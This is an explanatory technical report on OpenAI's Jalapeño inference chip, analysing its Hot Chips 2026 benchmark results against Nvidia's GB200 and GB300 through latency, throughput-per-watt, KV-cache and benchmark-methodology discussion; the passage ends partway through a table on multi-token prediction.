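# OpenAI's Jalapeño inference chip and its Hot Chips 2026 results against Nvidia's GB300

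## What did OpenAI announce?

Jalapeño is a chip that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, designed for inference, which means running a trained language model to produce answers. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled it in June 2026 and promised performance figures later. OpenAI released the figures on 25 August 2026 during Hot Chips, an annual conference at Stanford where engineers present new processors. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, gave a talk there with Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary, titled "You Can Just Build Things … Chips" (Hot Chips, 2026).

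OpenAI published the results on its website the same day. They cover three open models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1, and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the chip processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per second for each kilowatt of rated power as the Nvidia systems in the comparison, and it finished its answers 1.7 to 3.6 times faster.

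Jalapeño does not train models, and OpenAI does not plan to sell it. Ho told Axios that the company needs too many of the chips itself (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*). In a second post that day, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) placed Jalapeño alongside the accelerators OpenAI gets from other suppliers.

OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom and Celestica, and described the division of labour in its June announcement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designed the accelerator, using its knowledge of its own models and the software that serves them. Broadcom turned that design into a physical chip layout and supplies the networking, including the Tomahawk switches that connect the chips. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, provides the boards, racks and system assembly. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese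 manufacturer TSMC makes the main piece of silicon.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Suppose a user pastes in an 8,000-token report and gets back a 1,000-token summary, about the same size as the requests in OpenAI's test. An inference chip handles this request in two phases.

In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and the user sees no output until this finishes. A model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. During prefill, the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Because the chip does so much arithmetic per fetch, the speed of that arithmetic mainly determines how long prefill takes.

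Prefill also leaves something behind. Language models rely on attention, a mechanism through which each token draws on the tokens before it. For every token, each layer of the model computes a "key", which later tokens use to judge how relevant this one is to them, and a "value", which holds the information they then take from it. Keys and values stay the same when more text arrives, so the chip stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for a single request:

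bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

The first 2 accounts for the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the formula gives roughly a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000. Older designs needed much more cache. GPT-3 would need 618 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, compared with 350 gigabytes for its weights.

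In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time. For each of the summary's 1,000 tokens, the chip reads the weights from memory again, reads the whole KV cache, does a little arithmetic and adds an entry to the cache.

The weights of Llama 3 70B fill 140 gigabytes, and the cache for the 8,000-token report adds 2.6. One of the graphics processors (GPUs) in Nvidia's GB200 can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so reading everything once takes about 18 milliseconds. This limits the answer to roughly 56 tokens a second, even if nothing else causes any delay. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per weight, would take the same GPU less than a tenth of a millisecond, so its arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of the 18 milliseconds.

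This is what engineers mean when they call decode "memory-bound", and faster arithmetic barely speeds it up. The imbalance has grown. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs, measured on 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or one of Google's TPUs, solely for language-model inference. Most inference hardware derives from training hardware, and training resembles prefill much more than decode.

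Both phases count towards end-to-end latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the last token. This latency roughly equals the wait for the first token plus the number of remaining tokens times the wait between them. If the first token arrives after 0.3 seconds and each later token takes 2 milliseconds, the 1,000-token summary takes about 2.3 seconds. Decode accounts for 2 of those seconds, so a chip that only halved prefill time would barely help this user.

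The three models in OpenAI's test are all mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, has 256 experts in a layer. Using only a few experts reduces the arithmetic and memory reads for each token, but all the experts must stay in memory, and the chips that hold them must constantly exchange data.

### Many users at once

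A chip that serves one user at a time wastes most of its capacity because its arithmetic units sit idle. The usual remedy is batching, where the system works on many users' answers together and produces a token for each of them every time it reads the weights.

When the same GPU serves ten users, each with an 8,000-token report, it still reads the 140 gigabytes of weights once per round, but it also reads ten KV caches, for a total of 166 gigabytes. A round takes about 21 milliseconds. Each user's speed drops from 56 tokens a second to 48, while the total for all users rises from 56 to about 480. At small batch sizes, the higher total is worth the slowdown for each user.

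This gets worse as the batch grows, because users share the weights but not the caches. Patel and Singh point out that the attention part of decode therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size. The caches also take up memory. In the example, the GPU's 186 gigabytes would have no room for a sixteenth user by the time the answers were finished. For a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, *PipeMax* (2026) puts the cache for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each at about 133 gigabytes.

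Operators therefore have to trade throughput, the tokens a system handles per second across all its users, against speed for each user. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

It follows that one number cannot describe how fast an inference system is. Engineers measure it at many settings and plot the results as a curve. Here is an invented system at four settings:

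| Setting | Users at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |
| C | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |
| D | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Nobody should run this system at setting C, because B gives each user more speed and also produces more in total. Among A, B and D there is no such easy verdict: any move that improves one column costs something in the other. Those three settings make up the Pareto frontier, which SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier* defines as the points that no other measured point beats on both counts. (SemiAnalysis is the research firm behind InferenceX, the public benchmark that OpenAI used.)

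A second hypothetical system draws the same power. It handles 3,000 tokens a second in total when each user gets 20 tokens a second, and 2,000 when each user gets 100. That is 1.5 times the first system's total at the slower speed and 10 times at the faster one, and a company could honestly advertise either figure.

OpenAI's two headline ranges come from opposite ends of this kind of curve. The gain of 1.5 to 1.9 times in work per watt is for peak throughput, when the systems are full of users. The latency gain, with answers arriving up to 3.6 times sooner, fits a nearly empty system, because the answer times in OpenAI's appendix match the shortest waits between tokens that it lists, and a system reaches those only when it is nearly empty. The ranges therefore do not mean that Jalapeño achieves both gains at the same time. OpenAI's broader claim is that Jalapeño sits on the Pareto frontier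 across the range it tested, ahead of the other systems at both ends and in between.

### One token at a time, or several

Software offers another way around the memory limit. In ordinary decoding, or single-token prediction, the large model makes one full pass for every token it writes. Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of a pass, and it works like this:

1. A small, cheap predictor drafts the next few tokens, say seven.
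2. The large model checks all seven in a single pass. It can do so because the drafted tokens are already there to read, much as a prompt is during prefill.
3. The system keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects, and puts the large model's own choice in that place.

If the large model accepts only the first four of the seven draft tokens, one pass produces five tokens. If it accepts all seven, the pass also supplies the next token, for a total of eight. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a slide from OpenAI's talk that showed this case. The drafts don't reduce output quality if the implementation is exact. SemiAnalysis' *Speculative decoding* explains that the large model's output then follows the same probabilities as it would without them.

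Multi-token prediction is a form of speculative decoding that drafts tokens with an extra component trained along with the model, instead of a separate draft model. According to vLLM (2026), a widely used open-source project for serving models, the component's first step is to combine the large model's internal state with the current token and predict the one after it. The method uses spare computing capacity to reduce memory reads. Large batches leave less spare capacity, and SemiAnalysis' *Multi-token prediction* warns that the benefit may shrink there.

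Jalapeño ran with single-token prediction throughout. OpenAI's appendix labels all three headline comparisons as single-token, although ServeTheHome said in its live report that the Nvidia baselines used multi-token prediction. The Nvidia system used multi-token prediction only for DeepSeek R1, in a separate chart.

### The Nvidia systems in the comparison

GB200 and GB300 both belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Vera Rubin. Strictly, a GB200 is a module that joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace processor, a general-purpose chip that runs the surrounding software. Nvidia sells these modules in a liquid-cooled rack, the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. Fast links let the 72 GPUs work like one very large GPU. OpenAI's charts, however, list "GB200" at 1,200 watts, which is the power rating of a single GPU package.

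The GB300 rack has the same layout, with an improved GPU called Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia lists the GPU at 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the earlier Blackwell, with 288 gigabytes of memory, about 50% more than in the GB200. Its power rating is also higher, at 1,400 watts. Nvidia lists the same memory bandwidth for both racks, up to 576 terabytes a second, or 8 per GPU. On paper, the GB300 should therefore be clearly better at prefill and have room for larger batches, but a single user waiting on decode would gain much less.

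OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the GB200 on GPT-OSS, and with the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. The headline ranges combine these comparisons, which makes it easy to match a result with the wrong Nvidia system. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* puts "up to 1.9x" next to the GB300's wattage, although the article names both systems. The 1.9x figure comes from the GPT-OSS comparison with the older GB200. Against the GB300, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.7 times as much work per watt and answered 3.4 to 3.6 times sooner.

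## How was Jalapeño tested?

OpenAI measured the chip with InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched as InferenceMAX in October 2025. The software that serves language models improves every few days, so speed measurements soon go out of date. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) described automated tests that ran every night on hundreds of Nvidia and AMD chips, with the results on a free public dashboard.

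SemiAnalysis renamed the benchmark when it released version 2 in February 2026. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that a full round of tests then used close to 1,000 GPUs and included the GB300 rack for the first time. Eventually there were too many combinations of chip, model and software to test every night. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, a test now reruns when part of its configuration changes, for instance after a driver update. The code is open, and every point on the dashboard links to its script and public log, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run.

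Nvidia and AMD lend hardware and help to tune it, and Chen and colleagues asked both to keep their settings close to the ones they recommend to customers. OpenAI has supported the project since its launch, when its infrastructure chief, Peter Hoeschele, endorsed it. The comparison with Jalapeño is fairer than most comparisons between rivals because Nvidia's own engineers worked on Nvidia's figures, whereas a company tuning its competitor's hardware has little reason to do it well.

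### How the tests produce a curve

In each test, a server program runs the model on the chips while a second program simulates users. The second program keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, sending a new one as soon as an old one finishes. This number is called the concurrency, so a test at concurrency 16 keeps 16 requests in progress. The run lasts long enough that delays at the start hardly affect the averages.

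Chen and colleagues chose three request sizes. The first, with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, represents chat. The second, with 1,024 in and 8,192 out, represents models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI published results for the third, with 8,192 in and 1,024 out, which represents summarising and is usually called 8k/1k. OpenAI's charts call the workload "nominal" 8k/1k, and the original method picks each input length at random between 80% and 100% of the stated figure, so a prompt has roughly 6,550 to 8,192 tokens.

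Chen and colleagues used random tokens as prompts so that the server could not save work by reusing results from passages it had already processed. Real services do save work this way, and how much they save depends heavily on what their users are doing.

SemiAnalysis repeats the test at many levels of concurrency and varies how it divides the model among the chips. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of each layer, and all the chips work on the same token at once. Splitting the earlier Llama 3 70B example across eight GPUs would leave each GPU an eighth of the weights and cache to read. The read would take 2.2 milliseconds instead of 18, and the ceiling for a single user would rise from 56 tokens a second to almost 450. Real systems fall well short of that, partly because the chips have to combine their partial results at every layer.

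Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by expert parallelism, in which each chip holds whole experts and tokens go to the chips with the experts they need. Patel and colleagues note that this exchange adds more overhead than the one in tensor parallelism, and that with few users some chips may have much more work than others. Tensor parallelism therefore tends to work better when the system has few users.

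Testing one system at five levels of concurrency, with four ways to divide the model, would give 20 points, the best of which form its Pareto frontier. Neighbouring points on the frontier can come from quite different set-ups, just as an operator would choose different set-ups for a quiet night and a busy afternoon.

### The Jalapeño runs

In its Hot Chips talk, reported by ServeTheHome, OpenAI explained why it chose the three models. GPT-OSS 120B, the smallest, tests how short the wait between tokens can get. Kimi K2.5, the largest, tests how well the work spreads over many chips. OpenAI picked DeepSeek R1 as a good case for speculative decoding, a reason that applies only to the separate chart in which the GB300 used multi-token prediction. OpenAI did not design the chip around any of the three models.

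Two of the models had been in the benchmark from the start. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek's design as the closest open match for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-OSS 120B as the closest match for GPT-5 mini. They were partly guessing, because OpenAI keeps those models' designs secret. If they guessed well, the test used reasonable stand-ins for what OpenAI was serving in autumn 2025.

By August 2026, the stand-in models were no longer the latest. Shan and colleagues objected that Nvidia and AMD had already published results for two newer and larger open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and that such models are harder to get running on a new chip. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.5.

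All the results come from A0 silicon, the first version of Jalapeño to come back from the factory. The early runs used tensor parallelism across the eight chips on one tray of OpenAI's rack. Within eight days, OpenAI had a large model running across 32 chips on multiple trays. For GPT-OSS at higher concurrency, OpenAI switched to expert parallelism across eight chips.

Jalapeño also ran without disaggregation, a technique that Nvidia systems often use. A disaggregated system runs prefill on one group of chips and decode on another, so that a long new prompt does not delay answers already in progress. In the February results for DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues found that disaggregation raised the output of each GPU at almost every speed per user. The headline charts exclude results with multi-token prediction for both sides, but their labels don't rule out disaggregation for Nvidia, so Jalapeño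 was probably compared with Nvidia systems that used it.

The headline comparisons did not use multi-token prediction, which removes one way the random prompts could have distorted them. Multi-token prediction relies on a drafting component to guess upcoming tokens, and a component trained on real text may guess unusually badly or unusually well on artificial text.

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the July 2026 frontier, the best InferenceX results for other accelerators at that time. The date matters because the software keeps improving. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the output of Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek R1 doubled at some speeds per user without any change to the chip. The GB200's peak output rose by 20% in little more than a month. If Nvidia had raised output by another 20% in the weeks before the talk, OpenAI's smallest lead in work per watt would have shrunk from 1.5 times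 to about 1.25.

### Who ran the tests, and were the answers right?

OpenAI supplied the numbers. It also invited SemiAnalysis to its laboratory, where Shan and colleagues ran InferenceX on the chip with OpenAI's engineers and verified the runs. They did not run the full suite. Outsiders cannot repeat the runs as they can with an Nvidia system, because OpenAI had only engineering samples of the chip in August and does not plan to sell it.

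SemiAnalysis checked accuracy as well as speed. A speed test measures how fast a chip produces tokens, not whether they are correct. The DeepSeek and Kimi runs used MXFP4, which stores each number in four bits, with a scale factor shared by a small block of numbers. This coarse rounding can make a model less accurate. New chips also need new kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention, and a fast kernel can still produce wrong results.

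The check used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level maths word problems. Jalapeño scored on par with Nvidia chips on all three models. This kind of check can catch serious faults. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a set-up for another model, MiniMax M3, that scored zero on GSM8K because its KV cache never reached the chips that needed it.

GSM8K problems are only a few sentences long, and some faults appear only with long prompts. The same article describes a disaggregated system that was tested on finding 128 planted facts in prompts of 127,500 tokens. It found two because parts of the cache had landed in the wrong places, and it found all 128 after a repair. A benchmark that measured only speed would have missed the fault. Jalapeño's GSM8K result makes a basic error in the arithmetic or the kernels unlikely, but it doesn't show that the chip works correctly on prompts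 of that length.

### What 8k/1k leaves out

In the 8k/1k test, each request is independent. The server processes a new prompt, generates an answer and discards the cache. A coding agent, by contrast, reads a file, asks the model what to do, runs a command and asks again, and each time it sends the whole session history with the latest result. After 50 such turns the prompt is very long, and the server has already processed nearly all of it.

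A server can exploit this by keeping the KV cache from the previous turn and running prefill only on the new text. Engineers call this prefix caching because the reusable part always comes at the beginning of the prompt. With prefix caching, the chip does much less prefill for each request but has to hold a long cache for every session, including sessions waiting for a command to finish.

Those caches soon outgrow the fast memory beside the processor. The server can offload some of them to the host computer's ordinary memory and fetch them back later. Quilici and colleagues cite a test on AMD's software in which fetching the cache for 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. Whether a system saves this time depends on its host memory, the connection to that memory and the software that manages the transfers, none of which the 8k/1k test exercises.

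A large service also has to route each request to the chips that hold its cache. One GB200 set-up had divided its cache into four separate parts, and a session that returned to the wrong part had to start from the beginning. As a result, only 28.8% of the text in requests was already stored, when it should have been 96%.

Converting text into tokens, which happens on an ordinary processor, causes delays when the server repeats it for the whole conversation history at every turn. Nvidia's engineers cut this step from 185 milliseconds to 11 by converting only the new text. Jalapeño could generate about 130 tokens in 185 milliseconds on DeepSeek R1, so such a delay would waste a much larger share of a fast chip's time than a slow one's.

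Quilici and colleagues still see a use for fixed-length tests because, without caching and routing, the results mostly reflect the chip and its kernels. That makes 8k/1k a fair test of whether OpenAI built a good chip. It is a weaker guide to how a whole Jalapeño system would perform with agents, the use that OpenAI emphasises. Shan and colleagues warn that software that does well on 8k/1k may do worse on agent workloads.

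### AgentX

SemiAnalysis published AgentX, a test for this kind of traffic, on 24 August 2026, the day before OpenAI released its results. It replays recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. SemiAnalysis staff routed their own sessions through a program that recorded every request. They collected more than 8,000 sessions and 610 billion tokens, worth over $3 million at the prices they paid. The published version contains 393 sessions, all from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

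The difference from 8k/1k is large, as figures from Quilici and colleagues and from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* show:

| | 8k/1k | AgentX |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | about 6,550 to 8,192 | median 142,016; up to about 1 million |
| Output tokens per request | about 1,000 | median 444 |
| Text repeated from earlier requests | none | nearly all |
| Pause between an answer and the next request | none | median 3.84 seconds |
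| What the concurrency setting counts | requests | whole sessions |

In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a perfect cache could supply a median of 99.2% of a prompt. Applying that share to the median prompt leaves about 1,100 new tokens for prefill, far fewer than in the 8k/1k test. The cache, however, is about 18 times as long as in that test. For Llama 3 70B, it would take up about 47 gigabytes instead of 2.6, roughly all the memory left on one GPU of a GB200 after the weights are loaded. GPT-OSS 120B, the smallest model in OpenAI's test, could not take a request this long because it accepts at most about 131,000 tokens.

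The published sessions contain none of the staff's prompts or code. SemiAnalysis cut each recorded prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced each block with an identifier computed from that block and the ones before it. Prompts that began with the same text therefore begin with the same identifiers, so a server can reuse its cache exactly as it could have with the originals. For the replay, the test program fills the blocks with artificial text that resembles code.

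The program also reproduces the order and timing of the requests. It sends each request only after the model has answered the previous one and the recorded pause has passed, so a faster system gets further through a session in the same time. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent starts subagents, helpers that each take on part of the task with a fresh context. Several subagents can run in parallel, and the main agent often has to wait for them. Fifty sessions can therefore produce more than 50 requests at once, and then far fewer.

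A busy service doesn't start with empty caches, so each replay begins between a quarter and three quarters of the way through its session. The system then processes ten further requests to fill its caches before the measurement starts. The measurement lasted an hour at the launch, but the current instructions default to 30 minutes. Each replay also starts with its own marker, so that text cached from an earlier replay of the same session doesn't make the system look faster than it should.

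Artificial text would again distort speculative decoding, so SemiAnalysis measures how many drafted tokens each model accepts on real coding tasks and fixes the acceptance rate at that level during the replay.

AgentX also has limits. Its sessions come from the staff of one research firm, and another coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, would send different instructions and split the text into tokens differently. SemiAnalysis argues that Claude Code accounts for enough of the world's coding traffic to be fairly representative. The benchmark measures only how well the system serves the agent, not whether the agent's code works.

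Shan and colleagues prefer AgentX for comparing chips, but they had seen no AgentX result for Jalapeño when they published their article. Neither OpenAI nor SemiAnalysis seems to have announced one since. SemiAnalysis now lists Jalapeño among the chips in InferenceX but doesn't specify which workloads were run on it.

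## How large was the lead on each model?

OpenAI's appendix compares Jalapeño with one Nvidia system on each model, using the 8k/1k request size. In each pair below, Jalapeño's figure comes first.

| Model and Nvidia system | Peak throughput, mixed tokens/s per kW | End-to-end latency | Shortest time between tokens | Throughput at the Nvidia system's shortest time between tokens, mixed tokens/s per kW |
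|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s (1.7×) | 0.69 ms vs 1.87 ms (2.7×) | 22,935 vs 427 (54×) |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s (3.6×) | 1.43 ms vs 5.90 ms (4.1×) | 12,258 vs 118 (104×) |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s (3.4×) | 1.44 ms vs 5.48 ms (3.8×) | 6,744 vs 120 (56×) |

"Mixed" tokens are input and output tokens added together. At a time between tokens (TBT) of 1.43 milliseconds, one user gets about 700 output tokens a second. The kilowatt figures use the makers' power ratings for the chip packages: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Per package, the GB300 still handles more text than Jalapeño.

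### Which model gives which headline figure

Jalapeño's headline results range from 1.5 times the work per watt on Kimi to 1.9 times on GPT-OSS, and from 1.7 times lower latency on GPT-OSS to 3.6 times lower on DeepSeek. The Kimi and DeepSeek figures come from the comparisons with the GB300.

OpenAI did not publish a GB300 result for GPT-OSS, as TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out, but Nvidia's specifications allow a rough estimate. The GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the GB200, for about 1.17 times the rated power. If arithmetic alone set the peak, the GB300 would do nearly 1.3 times as much work per watt as the GB200, and Jalapeño's lead would shrink from 1.9 times to about 1.5. If memory bandwidth alone set it, the GB300 would use more power to do the same work, and the lead would grow to about 2.2 times. The lead over the GB300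 is probably between these two estimates, so it could be smaller or larger than 1.9 times.

OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño's advantage "widened further" in internal tests on its own frontier models, and suggests that the design becomes more valuable as workloads grow. It gave no figures for those tests. The public results don't show such a trend. Kimi K2.5 is larger than DeepSeek R1 and faced the same Nvidia system, yet Jalapeño's lead on Kimi is smaller in all four columns. (ServeTheHome called Kimi's gap the largest of the three in its live report, but it is not the largest on any of these measures.)

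A mixture-of-experts model's total size is a poor guide to its speed. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and Kimi K2.5 about 32 billion, which helps to explain why Jalapeño takes almost the same time between tokens on both. GPT-OSS uses only about 5 billion, and throughput on it is more than four times as high as on either of the others. Two large models and one small one are too few to establish how the lead changes with size, particularly since Jalapeño was compared with a different rival on the small one.

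### Tokens per joule

A watt is a joule per second, so tokens per second per watt equals tokens per joule, as Shan and colleagues note. On DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput, Jalapeño reached 19,641 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt, or 19.6 tokens per joule of rated power, compared with 11,781, or 11.8 per joule, for the GB300.

Most of those tokens are ones the model reads. The 8k/1k test has eight input tokens for every output token, so a ninth of the total is output:

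| DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixed tokens per joule | 19.6 | 11.8 |
| of which input | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| of which output | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Joules for a request of 9,000 tokens | 458 | 764 |

A 10-watt light bulb uses 458 joules in about 46 seconds and 764 joules in about 76 seconds. Both energy figures cover only the chip packages at their rated power and exclude networking, host processors and cooling.

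Both systems handled the same mix of input and output tokens, so counting the two separately doesn't change the ratio between the systems, but it does matter for interpreting the totals. On GPT-OSS, the 85,448 mixed tokens a second per kilowatt include roughly 9,500 output tokens, and the rest are input. Input and output tokens don't necessarily use the same amount of energy. A service whose users send short questions and get long answers would spend more of its time on decode and process far fewer mixed tokens per joule on either system. The ratio between Jalapeño and the GB300 could also be different for that service.

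### Where the seconds go

Jalapeño's fastest DeepSeek answer took 1.65 seconds. Generating about 1,000 output tokens at 1.43 milliseconds each took 1.43 seconds of that. The remaining 0.22 seconds covers everything before the first token, mainly prefill.

The same calculation for the GB300 gives 5.90 seconds of decode out of 5.99, so decode accounts for essentially all of the 4.3-second difference. Jalapeño's lead is 4.1-fold in time between tokens but only 3.6-fold in latency because its 0.22 seconds of prefill make up a larger share of its total time than prefill does on the GB300. If OpenAI halved Jalapeño's time between tokens without changing prefill, the answer would take a little over 0.9 seconds, rather than the 0.8 seconds that halving the whole latency would give.

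The 0.09 seconds left over for the GB300 after decoding is too small to trust. If the answers averaged 950 tokens instead of 1,000, the GB300's decode time would fall to 5.6 seconds and the leftover would rise to nearly 0.4. These numbers therefore can't show which system began its answer sooner on DeepSeek.

On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño's lead is 2.7 times in time between tokens but only 1.7 times in latency, a much bigger drop than on DeepSeek. The GB200 finished in 1.80 seconds at 1.87 milliseconds a token, so the average answer was at most about 960 tokens, shorter than the nominal length. If answer lengths varied in the same way as prompt lengths, the average would be 920 tokens. Decode would then have taken about 1.72 seconds on the GB200 and 0.63 on Jalapeño, leaving about 0.08 seconds before the first token on the GB200 and 0.40 on Jalapeño.

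On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño seems to have started its answer later than the GB200 and finished it sooner. The exact times depend on the guess of 920 tokens per answer, but the order should hold as long as answers averaged at least about 650 tokens and each system's latency and time between tokens come from the same run. OpenAI published no figures for time to the first token to confirm this. According to ServeTheHome, its talk presented time to the last token as the measure of user experience and set time to the first token aside. That choice makes sense for an agent that needs the complete answer before its next step. A person reading along in a chat window may care more about when the text begins, although few people would notice a third of a second.

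### Full systems and nearly empty ones

Jalapeño's 1.65-second answer comes from the low-load end of the curve. Shan and colleagues saw the chip exceed 700 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek R1 at concurrency 1.

At its shortest latency, Jalapeño finished a request of about 9,000 tokens in 1.65 seconds, or roughly 5,500 mixed tokens a second. If OpenAI used one eight-chip tray, rated at 5.6 kilowatts, that is about 970 tokens per second per kilowatt, a twentieth of the chip's peak. If it used its 32-chip set-up, the figure is about 240. OpenAI has not specified which set-up it used. In either case, a customer who wants the 1.65-second answer gives up nearly all of the throughput in the first column.

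The peak column compares each system's best throughput, and those two peaks may occur at different speeds per user. Only the last column of the appendix table compares the systems at the same speed per user.

### How a lead of 1.7 times becomes 104

For that last column, OpenAI compared how much each system could process at the highest speed per user that the Nvidia system reached. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 reached at most 169 tokens per second per user. At that speed, Jalapeño processed 12,258 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300 processed 118.

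The GB300's figure of 118 tokens per second per kilowatt is so low because several GPUs were serving one user. A user whose 9,000-token request finishes in 5.99 seconds accounts for about 1,500 mixed tokens a second. At 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, that takes nearly 13 kilowatts, the rated power of nine GB300 packages. The test probably used eight, a common group size, because its requests were somewhat shorter than 9,000 tokens. Shan and colleagues confirm that the GB200's equivalent point on GPT-OSS was at concurrency 1.

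Jalapeño at 169 tokens a second per user is nowhere near its own limit of 700, so it can share its chips among many users. With the same 13 kilowatts it could serve about 100 people at the speed the GB300 gave to one. The table shows how much of its own peak throughput each system keeps at the speed in question:

| Model | Speed per user, tokens/s | Jalapeño keeps | Nvidia system keeps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
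| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 535 | 27% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 169 | 62% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 182 | 37% | 1.0% |

The Nvidia systems lose 99% of their throughput on all three models. The difference between 104 on DeepSeek and 56 on Kimi therefore comes almost entirely from Jalapeño, which keeps more of its throughput on DeepSeek than on Kimi. SemiAnalysis found a 30-fold loss in another Nvidia configuration, which suggests that such a steep fall is normal for GPUs.

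These multiples are arithmetically correct, but they depend heavily on the speed at which the chips are compared. If the GB300 could serve two people at 150 tokens a second each instead of one at 169, its throughput would rise by more than three quarters. Jalapeño's would change much less, so the 104-fold lead would drop to around 60. A little beyond 169 tokens a second, the GB300 has no result, so there is no ratio to calculate. Quoting "100 times the throughput" without the speed omits that the figure applies near 169 tokens a second, where few operators would choose to run.

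A comparison in the middle of the curve is more useful. On Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second per user, Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño at more than nine times the next-best chip. Their charts divide by all the electricity a data centre draws from the utility, not by the chips' ratings, so the figure is not exactly comparable with OpenAI's. Still, it shows roughly how the lead on Kimi grows with speed, from about 1.5 times when both systems are full to nine times at 100 tokens a second and 56 times at the fastest speed the GB300 can reach.

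On DeepSeek, at the GB300's top speed of 169 tokens a second per user, Jalapeño produces 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt. That is slightly above the GB300's peak of 11,781, which the GB300 reaches only when serving many users at once. Jalapeño can thus give every user the GB300's best speed for less energy per token than the GB300 needs at its most efficient. OpenAI promises "fast-mode inference at efficiencies previously available only in batched mode", and its DeepSeek results support that. On the other two models, Jalapeño at the GB300's top speed reaches 51% (GPT-OSS) and 57% (Kimi) of the GB300's peak throughput per kilowatt. That is a very good result, but fast answers on those models still take more energy per token than the GB300's most efficient ones. The claim may hold for them too if "fast mode" means a speed below the GB300's maximum.

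### When Nvidia uses multi-token prediction

Nvidia's customers commonly use multi-token prediction, but the figures in OpenAI's appendix exclude it. On that point ServeTheHome's live report conflicts with the appendix.

The appendix is right that the GB300 did not use multi-token prediction in the main comparison, as ServeTheHome's own account of the later slides shows. In the separate DeepSeek chart, where only the GB300 used it, Jalapeño's lead was about 1.5 times in peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times in latency, down from 1.7 and 3.6. The lead could not have shrunk this way if the GB300 had already been using multi-token prediction in the main comparison. TechRadar also reports the drop to roughly 1.5 times.

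The confusion is understandable, because ServeTheHome's reporter was typing during the talk and the remark accompanied a slide that explained speculative decoding before OpenAI had shown any results. The main chart that Shan and colleagues published that day is a different one, and it does show every rival with multi-token prediction. Even so, they found that Jalapeño beat Blackwell per watt in "almost all scenarios", and they consider the comparison with single-token results more like-for-like.

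The separate DeepSeek chart makes it possible to estimate what multi-token prediction did for the GB300, provided that Jalapeño's own results were the same in both comparisons:

| GB300 on DeepSeek R1 | Single-token | Multi-token (estimate) | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peak mixed tokens/s per kW | 11,781 | about 13,100 | about 1.1× |
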